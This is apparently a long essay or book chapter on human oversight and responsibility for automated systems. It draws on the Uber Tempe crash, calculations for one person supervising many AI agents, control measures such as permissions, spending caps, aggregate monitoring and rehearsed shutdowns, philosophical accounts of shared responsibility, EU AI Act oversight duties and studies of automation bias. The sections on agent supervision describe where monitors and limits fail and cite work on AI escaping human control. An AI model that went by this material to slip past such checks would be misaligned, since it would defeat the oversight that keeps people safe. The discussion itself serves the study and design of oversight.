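But the case for the hierarchy gets weaker towards the top. An attentive operator or Volvo's brakes would probably have prevented the crash, but it is much less clear that a state permit would have. California required one, but the conditions the NTSB lists for it do not include a second operator, and Uber might well have met them on paper. For roads faster than 25 miles per hour, Pennsylvania later asked for either a second operator or extra training, but it drew up that guidance partly in response to the Tempe crash. A model that finds a failure at every level can also make the failures look equally important, even though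 the evidence for some is much stronger.

The criminal proceedings followed the single-operator model. A county attorney found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The NTSB's report was feedback to the upper levels of control. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and have experts evaluate the applications. When the report came out, twenty months after the crash, Arizona had changed nothing, and any other company could still test there as Uber had.

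### One supervisor, many agents

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car. But the economic appeal of automation is in having one person supervise many vehicles or many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software), which leaves her less attention for each one.

Suppose a supervisor has *N* agents and each takes *r* actions an hour that could matter, such as sending an email or changing a record. If she never rests and loses no time switching between agents, she has 3,600 / (*N* × *r*) seconds to check each action. The table assumes one such action per agent per minute (*r* = 60) and 30 seconds for a proper check.

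| Agents | Seconds per action | Share of actions she can check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 20% |
| 50 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2% |

With three agents, each action gets 20 seconds, the time the Israeli officers reported spending on each of Lavender's targets. Agents probably act faster than this calculation assumes, leaving the supervisor even less time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who face repeated approval requests stop reading them closely.

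She could check a random sample instead. Suppose 100 agents take 6,000 actions an hour, and one in a hundred is harmful. Her sample of 120 will contain, on average, 1.2 of the 60 harmful actions. She has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one in the first hour, and about a 97% chance within three hours. Sampling is therefore a fairly quick way to find out that something is wrong with her agents, but nearly all the harmful actions will get through until she intervenes.

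Software could also pick out the suspicious actions for her. If it flags 2% of them, she has 120 flags an hour and just enough time to check each one, but she will never see a harmful action that the filter misses. Uber moved to a filter of this kind after the crash. It had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, so if every operator drove for four hours, each supervisor would have had about 64 hours of footage to watch. The new cameras sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent the supervisor a report.

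A remote supervisor of a fleet of driverless cars can ignore most of them most of the time but must be free when one needs her. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. With 20 cars, the chance that at least two need her at a given moment is about 1.7%. With 100 cars, it is about 26%. In practice, cars that run the same software on the same streets do not fail independently. A flooded road or a bad update could stop dozens at once, and a fleet staffed for average demand would then have too few supervisors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, mentions correlated failure as a drawback of using several agents together.

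### Limits that do not need constant attention

A person with 100 agents is in much the same position as Uber's managers. She cannot watch every action, so she has to control the conditions under which the agents act.

The first of these is what the agents have permission to do. Zhu and Cai distinguish systems that only recommend actions, systems that take reversible actions with approval, and systems that change things directly. They also emphasise the software around a model, which they call the harness and which holds the passwords, limits rates and costs, and can require approval for certain steps. Permissions are easiest to enforce when an agent must send structured requests that name an operation and its details, because the receiving service can check who sent each one, reject what is not allowed and keep a record. An agent that works through a screen with a mouse and keyboard can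 reach far more, and its actions are harder to verify. For this reason, Zhu and Cai think that a laboratory agent restricted to approved procedures, with physical safety locks, may deserve more trust than an agent with seemingly harmless tasks but unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

Spending and rate limits cap the damage even when nobody foresaw its cause. They have to apply to the whole team of agents as well as to each agent. If 100 agents may each spend $200 a day, together they can lose $20,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit.

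Aggregate monitoring means watching totals and patterns, such as the number of refunds per hour, instead of single actions. The figures should come from the bank account or the database. Zhu and Cai warn against asking the same model whether it believes it has succeeded.

Someone must be able to stop the agents and must have practised doing it. Uber halted road testing in all its locations the day after the crash, which was fairly easy because the cars were not carrying passengers and nobody depended on them. Other systems can be harder to stop. A team of agents may be halfway through a thousand orders or have started other agents, and a driverless car cannot simply stop in the middle of a motorway. Zhu and Cai caution that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. A rehearsal shows how long a safe stop takes and what it breaks. It also fits Rasmussen's advice to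 make the limits of safe operation visible and to let people learn to cope near them.

These measures work best in combination. Suppose a company's team of agents can spend at most $1,000 an hour, monitoring reveals a fault within three hours, and a rehearsed shutdown takes half an hour. The company can lose at most $3,500 over those 3.5 hours, whatever the fault is. If nobody has rehearsed the shutdown, the company does not know how long it will take and cannot calculate the maximum loss.

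### Harm within the limits

One objection to control through limits is that an agent can do harm without exceeding any of them, as happened in Tempe. Uber restricted its software to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour, and most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The car was within all these limits when it killed Herzberg. The road was dry, the car was on its route, and the software recorded a top speed of just under 45 in the seconds before the crash.

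One answer is to set tighter limits. When Uber resumed testing, it drove at no more than 25 miles per hour. At that speed, a car has about a third of the energy and braking distance it has at 44. The lower limit therefore protects a pedestrian even if the software misclassifies her in a way no engineer predicted. The lower limit also makes the car much less useful, and every limit on an agent involves the same trade-off between safety and usefulness.

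Some harms do not affect the quantities that limits cap. An agent allowed to grant refunds of up to $50 might wrongly refuse them to hundreds of customers. A monitor for overspending would not detect this because the agent would have spent nothing. The customers would know about the refusals, but they have no control over the agent. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent but without authority over it need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. In Leveson's terms, their complaints are feedback that the company's instruments cannot supply. Limits on individual actions also remain necessary where one action can kill somebody, because a cap on the total would not make that death acceptable.

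The other objection, which Mitchell and colleagues argue, is that supervising automated systems erodes the skills supervision requires. People who hand over a task practise it less, lose track of what the system is doing, and are least ready to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The argument rests on decades of research into older kinds of automation and on early studies of agents, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If developers also train models on users' approvals, careless approvals would make the next model worse by reinforcing mistakes that the feedback should correct.

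Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep up their practical skills. A spending cap, by contrast, works even while the supervisor is asleep. But somebody has to set it, and when it repeatedly blocks useful work, the easiest response is to raise it. This is another example of the drift Rasmussen described. He expected people to use up any extra margin that safety engineers gave them.

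Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the worry as a gap, *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, limit and interrupt them. They admit that neither term has an agreed unit and that a widening gap does not prove that control is already inadequate. A company that goes from 10 agents to 100 with the same supervisor has probably widened the gap, though its control may still be adequate if the agents are well limited.

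They also hold that people can hand over work without losing control, as long as they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the system with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. The ability to replace the system tends to disappear unnoticed, as staff who knew how to do the work leave or forget. A company can test whether it still has that ability by switching its agents off for a day and having its staff do the work. The test is likely to become more expensive the longer the company waits.

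## Responsibility when many people share control

The criminal courts punished one person for the Tempe crash, although investigators had also found failings at Uber and in Arizona's government. It is hard to say who should answer for harm when nobody controlled everything that led to it. Philosophers explain this difficulty as a problem of many hands or as a responsibility gap, and the two explanations imply different remedies.

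### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the idea to software. She listed it with three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as a fact of life, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. The Ethics Unwrapped teaching case *Therac-25* applies her list to a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

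The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With ordinary products, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by describing what the product will do. A user who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. This transfer fails when a machine keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic. Matthias thinks nobody has enough control over such behaviour to take responsibility for it.

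In a many-hands case, plenty of people did something relevant, but each contribution looks too small for the size of the harm. In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for being responsible at all. An inquiry that establishes who did what makes progress with many hands, whereas in a true gap a complete record would only confirm that nobody qualifies. (The accountability gaps in Verdiesen's framework are a separate matter, since there somebody may well be responsible but cannot or need not explain.)

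The lift is not a convincing example of a responsibility gap. Although its manufacturer could not foresee this particular wait, it could foresee that a lift which learns by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody, and it could have capped the waiting time. Thompson (2017) makes the general point about organisations in *Designing Responsibility*. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

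Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article that shares its title with Article 36's paper, constructs a harder case. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, for instance that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who could be responsible:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it will also make choices they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
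- The commander accepts a risk when she sends the weapon out, as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, she would be punished for a choice that was not hers.
- The machine cannot be responsible unless people can punish it, and they cannot punish something that does not suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be responsible themselves. He argues that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

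The argument depends on the claim that the weapon really chooses. Sparrow conceded that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were much like other long-range weapons that can go astray. One can also reply that officers who know a weapon is unpredictable, and use it anyway, are responsible for what follows. This reply closes much of the gap in responsibility. But Sparrow could answer that taking a reckless risk is a lesser wrong than ordering a massacre, so an officer convicted of the massacre would still have grounds to complain.

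### Miller's drone crew

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, gives that reply to the gap and adds an account of how people who act together share responsibility. It has four steps:

1. People act jointly when each intentionally does her part, believing correctly that together they will achieve an end that each of them has, and that each has only because the others have it too.
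2. Collective responsibility belongs to those individuals. Each is responsible for her own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.
3. Institutions attach responsibilities to roles. Some of these are moral duties that people had anyway, but others are new, and a person acquires them by taking the role.
4. An institution can therefore close a responsibility gap by redesigning its roles, so that somebody has a duty that nobody had before.

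Miller's example is a drone strike. A soldier sees a man digging in the distance and reports that he is planting a bomb. A drone overhead sends back close-up images from several angles, and members of its crew study them and correctly conclude that the soldier is right. Their commander gives the order, and the operator fires. The people who study the images perform what Miller calls an epistemic action, which aims at knowledge, while the operator's action is kinetic. All of them, including the soldier, are jointly morally responsible for killing the man. Institutional responsibility may be narrower, because the army's rules could make the commander alone answer for the strike. Miller thinks there is a case for rules that hold the whole crew jointly responsible, at least for very bad outcomes that they could have avoided.

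He reduces the crew to an analyst and an operator to show what makes the action joint. The operator will fire only if the analyst tells her that the man is planting a bomb, and the analyst reports it because she expects the operator to act on it. Both want the man killed if, and only if, they know he is planting a bomb.

Suppose the analyst and the operator are wrong, and the man they killed was mending a water pipe. Both share responsibility for his death, because the analyst described the pictures to inform the decision to fire, and the operator adopted the analyst's judgement as her basis for firing. They need not be equally to blame. If the analyst skipped half the footage, for example, the operator may have had no way of knowing.

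### An AI system in the analyst's place

Miller also imagines machines doing both jobs. The machine that fires would depend on the one that analyses, but the analysing machine would classify the man the same way whether or not anything fired. Each would pursue a goal that somebody had programmed into it, but they would not share a goal, so they would not be acting jointly. They also could not hold institutional roles in the full sense, because such roles carry moral duties that a machine cannot recognise.

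An army is more likely to replace only the analyst. Suppose the software reports a bomb with 96% confidence. Miller's premises imply that the joint action would then include only the soldier, the commander and the operator, because the software does not itself have the end that the man should die only if he is guilty. Nobody in the crew would have the analyst's duty to determine correctly what the man is doing. The operator would do exactly what she did before, but she would rely on a percentage instead of a colleague who would have to answer for a careless judgement. Sparrow saw this problem with fighter pilots who act on a computer's identification of friend or foe. The pilot still makes the decision, but it is unclear who is responsible for the information behind it.

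Somebody has to take over the analyst's duty. The people who built the software fit Miller's definition badly, though they are obvious candidates. An engineer who labelled pictures of men digging may never have heard of this crew, so the engineer and the crew hardly share an end. Miller does give designers and manufacturers a share of responsibility if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon's behaviour was unpredictable. But that share seems to come from knowing about a risk rather than from acting jointly. His account works well for a crew but less well for a supply chain, where the problem of many hands is often worst.

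Miller would keep a human analyst when there is time. The software picks out a possible target, such as a camouflaged vehicle in a forest, and the analyst checks it against close-up images. The commander accepts the analyst's judgement, and the operator locks the weapon on to the target. This works only if the analyst doesn't rely too much on the software's suggestion.

Miller describes a case in which a single attacker near civilians would do massive harm if not stopped, and events move too fast for anyone to judge reliably whether to override the weapon. He thinks that using the weapon could still be justified in some settings, and that the commanders who jointly decided to deploy it would then be responsible for the result.

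### Companies and states as agents

Miller holds that only human beings bear moral responsibility. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as companies, courts and states, are agents in their own right. If they are right, a company could literally control an AI system. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) distinguishes such groups from people who act together without forming a new agent, such as friends carrying a sofa downstairs. On this view, Miller's drone crew probably acts jointly, while the air force it serves in is a group agent, so both accounts could apply to the same strike.

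To conclude that a company or state controls a system, we need at least five premises. List defends the first four, and the fifth extends the argument from the group to the machine.

1. An agent is anything that represents how the world is, has goals and acts on them. This is a low bar, and List accepts that even a thermostat can be seen as clearing it.
2. Some organised groups are agents in this sense. List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals to them, which is a provisional reason to believe that the goals are real. Anthony Quinton, another philosopher, thought such talk was a metaphor for what the members want.
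3. A group's decisions are distinct from its members' decisions. But a group can do nothing unless some of its members act.
4. A group can judge whether its choices are right, and it could have chosen otherwise. One might object that an ethics committee's judgement is only the judgement of the people on it. List himself finds the requirement of free choice "trickier" than the others.
5. What the system does depends on what the group decides. This may simply be false, because a company can govern its own decisions well and still have little influence on how its software behaves.

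The arithmetic of voting supports the third premise. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same thing can happen on a company's board. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an AI system, and the company's rules allow this only if the system is accurate, lawful and properly supervised.

| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Supervised? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
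| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors unanimously reject the release if they vote on it directly, but the company releases the system if they vote on each requirement and base the decision on those results.

The example shows that a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. The members may still be responsible for it, because any of these directors could have pointed out the result and asked for another vote. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise think that philosophers have been too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility.

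The fifth premise matters most for AI. List requires a group to have control over its own choices. Uber had that control when it decided to put one person in each car instead of two, but it had much less control over how its software would respond to someone crossing a road at night. We can therefore hold Uber responsible for its choices without believing that it controlled the car.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List treats companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can be fit to bear responsibility, he sees no reason in principle why a future AI system could not be. He would let organisations use autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if either the system meets the conditions for responsibility or its legal representatives accept full responsibility, perhaps backed by assets or insurance.

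*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that moral competence is too much to demand of machines, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check their quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group fills the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. The second objection is good because a company could sign its liability over to an empty subsidiary.

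### Blame for the nearest person

The public may blame one person for an accident, whatever philosophers conclude about sharing responsibility. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) studies several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a complex automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. John Naughton's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in Uber's car.

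These well-known disasters are not a random sample, so they show how blame can fall on an operator but not how often it does. The operator may also have done something wrong, as Uber's had.

The operator in the drone crew with an AI analyst is in this position. The log shows that she fired, but somebody else decided long before that 96% confidence was good enough, and an investigator may struggle to find out who. Redesigning the roles could make things worse. If the army responded to a mistaken strike by appointing a "target verifier" with a few seconds for each target, it would be giving somebody a new duty, as Miller recommends, but in practice that person's role would be to take the blame.

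### Whether sharing lets everyone escape

The most common complaint about shared responsibility is that it leaves nobody responsible. Thompson gives the example of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which wrote 567 pages on what had gone wrong in American government and deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. He may have been right about the politics, but Thompson thinks that a report that holds no individual responsible gives future officials too little guidance.

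The complaint rests partly on a misunderstanding, because joint responsibility is not divided among the people who share it. If five people carry out a strike that kills someone, each is responsible, together with the others, for the whole killing, and adding a sixth person does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. If it excused one official, it would excuse the others too, and nobody would be responsible for something that several people did. He would count an official's act as a cause if the result would not have happened without it in a situation where nobody else's act was enough to produce that result.

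Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm caused by AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck owes the parents an explanation, although he may deserve no blame. If the lorry drives itself, many people involved in its development and use could owe the parents an explanation. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. The parents may receive a dozen explanations, with each person pointing to someone else's decision.

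One remedy is to make named people responsible in advance. Thompson wants organisations to appoint overseers who monitor how the organisation works and change it, or recommend changes, before it fails. If the overseers neglect this duty, we know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. Overseers have to be independent and well informed, but these requirements conflict because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson notes that his solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people, though with clearer duties.

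Armed forces already have named roles, and Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replying to Sparrow, that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. The law partly supports this. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

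But the doctrine assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and Miller points out that a machine cannot commit one because it has no intentions. The doctrine therefore applies less easily to a commander who ignores her weapon's errors than to one who ignores her crew's crimes. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) add in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it is disputed whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and unclear when a developer's work would amount to taking part in one. The rules on state responsibility avoid some of these difficulties, since a state can be held responsible for a breach by any of its agents without anyone being convicted. But it may still be hard to establish which agent committed which breach.

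Corporate liability similarly makes a company itself responsible for harm. List discusses the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which almost 200 people died. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but legal proceedings focused on finding a guilty individual, and nobody was held liable to a degree that matched the disaster. If the company itself had been legally responsible, it could have faced fines or restrictions on its operations. List would go further and license powerful organisations in high-stakes fields only if they have procedures for judging their own conduct. Under this proposal, the ferry company would not have been allowed to operate if it lacked such procedures.

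Thompson thinks companies can be fined without first settling whether they are moral agents. He objects only to punishing the organisation alone, because that harms blameless members along with negligent ones. Miller would punish both institutions and individuals. He would base an institution's criminal liability on its members' joint responsibility and penalise commanders more heavily than subordinates. This seems the better approach, because a fine gives a company a reason to change, while individual penalties make it harder for managers to treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

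### Does a duty to answer bring control?

Being answerable for an outcome does not by itself give anyone control over it. In Kiener's example, a lorry driver must answer for an accident he could not prevent. Under strict liability, which List suggests for AI systems that cannot be responsible themselves, the owner or operator pays for harm even when not at fault. A change in the law can make someone answerable without changing what the machine does or who can stop it.

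Liability does give people a motive to act. List expects strict liability to encourage safer systems and to make owners buy insurance. Whether the motive leads to control depends on what the person can do about the system. A commander who must answer for the AI analyst can demand test results, insist on a higher confidence level or refuse to use it. An operator who has the same duty, but only a few seconds to decide and no access to the images, can fire or decline to fire without knowing which is right. Naming her as the responsible person would not satisfy the tracing condition either, because she does not understand what the software can do.

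Miller wants roles and technology designed so that the people in control can exercise moral judgement, which takes information, time and authority as well as a job title. Command responsibility has a similar safeguard, since a commander is liable for her forces only if she has effective control over them. An army that wants more control over its AI analyst should therefore give somebody the power to withdraw it and hold her accountable for how she uses that power. She could then stop the next strike, though she still could not recall a missile already fired.

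## Legal duties to have a human reviewer, and how reviewers perform

The European Union's AI Act will require many organisations to give somebody authority over the "high-risk" AI systems they use, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the drone crew or the F-16 pilot. Its oversight rules rely heavily on a person who can check and overrule the software, and researchers have tested how well people do this.

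### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 binds providers, the organisations that develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in 2026.

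When a biometric system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database, the deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they look at the same blurred photograph and confidence score. False matches can do the most damage when the users are police, border and asylum authorities, yet EU or national law can exempt these authorities from the second check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

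According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using it on them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the national authority.

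These duties fall on the provider and the deployer, not the reviewer. Article 14 lists what she must be able to do and Article 26 lists what she must have, but if she lacks any of it, the provider or the deployer has broken the law. The Act therefore regulates organisations more than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. It also gives reviewers some protection against the moral crumple zone that Elish described, although an employer can still blame a reviewer internally.

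Under the European Commission's *Article 17* text, providers must also run a quality management system that covers testing, incident reports and monitoring after sale, and includes an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a draft European standard for these systems would assign responsibility to top management. Deployers have no matching duty, so an employer that buys a hiring tool need not record who decided that recruiters get one minute per candidate, even though the company that makes the tool will have to record who is responsible for testing it.

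Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. In May 2026, before the Act's amendment, the European Commission's *Article 27* text applied this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how human oversight will work, and how they will handle complaints. They must send the results to the national authority. A bank that scores borrowers has to do this, while a private company that screens job applicants usually does not, although both decisions can greatly affect people.

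These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to write detailed standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law.

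### Automated decisions in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then generally let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

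Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an employer cannot avoid Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions merely by having somebody click "approve". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank clerk who signs the rejection letter does not take the matter outside Article 22. *Better together*, an article on fairness and oversight under the AI Act, traces the legal link between fairness and human intervention to this judgment and another on airline passenger data.

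Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but changed the rule on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British law now treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. It generally allows such decisions, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British organisation can therefore often wait to involve a human until somebody asks, whereas in the EU a decision is often lawful only because a human was involved in making it.

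In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what counts as meaningful human involvement and found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her view in the time available. Her independent view changes nothing if her manager expects her to agree with the software. The committee's recommendations are not law.

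### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, makes it harder for a reviewer to form her own view. She may follow the software's bad advice, or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Even a diligent reviewer can make these mistakes. If the software is right 98 times out of 100, nearly all her checks will find nothing wrong, so she has good reason to check less and may then miss the two errors.

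Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right and the very experienced ones about 45%.

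Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The same reviewer may make both mistakes, following the software when it confirms what she already believes and overruling it when it does not.

### Professionals with a discriminatory assistant

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers stop software from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

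The researchers first had more than 500 members of the public play the part of applicants. As a stand-in for doing a job, participants added up numbers against the clock. As a stand-in for repaying a loan, they received money and chose how much to return. The researchers used the results to train software to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version used neither.

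Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without software, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair version and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the discriminatory one, and followed neither very closely. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of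 the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always agreeing with the software.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination, and that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The first conclusion is right if we compare the reviewers with people who decide alone. But the generic software would probably have favoured men much more strongly than the reviewers did if it had decided alone. By ignoring it so often, the reviewers reduced the effect of its bias without removing it, but they also lost much of its useful advice.

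The experiment was also artificial, because the professionals saw only a short list of each applicant's characteristics, such as an age band and an interview score. Some participants later criticised the choice of characteristics and the weight each received.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but the interviews suggest that a warning about biased software will have little effect if the employer is happy with the results.

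### Reviewers who followed, and reviewers who corrected

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased software much more closely. In each of four trials, 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names or affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no recommendations in the first trial, then received simulated ones that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. With neutral advice or none, they chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

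These participants came from an online panel and were not recruiters, which may partly explain why they deferred more than the European professionals did. Bias fell by 13% when they first took an implicit association test, an inexpensive measure of how readily someone connects a group with certain ideas.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of how it worked and using it over several rounds.

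The same article acknowledges that review sometimes works, citing child welfare experts who corrected erroneous advice. A well-documented case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. For a time, a fault made the software show some wrong scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

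The hotline staff had spoken to the caller and could look up records about the family. The professionals in the European experiment had only the information the software used, so they had no independent way to tell whether its prediction was wrong. This probably explains part of the difference in results, although the two studies differ in many other ways. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly found in a case study of lending that human judgement is most valuable in ambiguous cases.

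### Oversight as a job

Most experiments are short, but a reviewer may have to do the same work for years. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines how specialists experience the work. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the system's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. They also wanted a clearly defined role and contact with other reviewers.

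Workload was less of a problem for the eight tutors who oversaw a learning assistant for three months. They found the job mostly tolerable and had enough freedom in how they did it. But Faas and colleagues also found that the tutors missed having a connection with the students whose conversations they read. Once the tutors could share comments with their colleagues, they wanted similar contact with students.

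A competent reviewer can still lack authority. The opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. Such a reviewer may know the work better than anyone else at the company, but a contractor is not in a strong position to stop a system that the company has paid for. The article also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how an organisation can pay for human review and get AI review instead.

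### What training and interfaces can fix

The workshop study draws on Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. A training course or a better screen would fix some failures of each condition, but only the organisation can fix others.

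| The reviewer needs | Training or an interface can | Only the organisation can |
|---|---|---|
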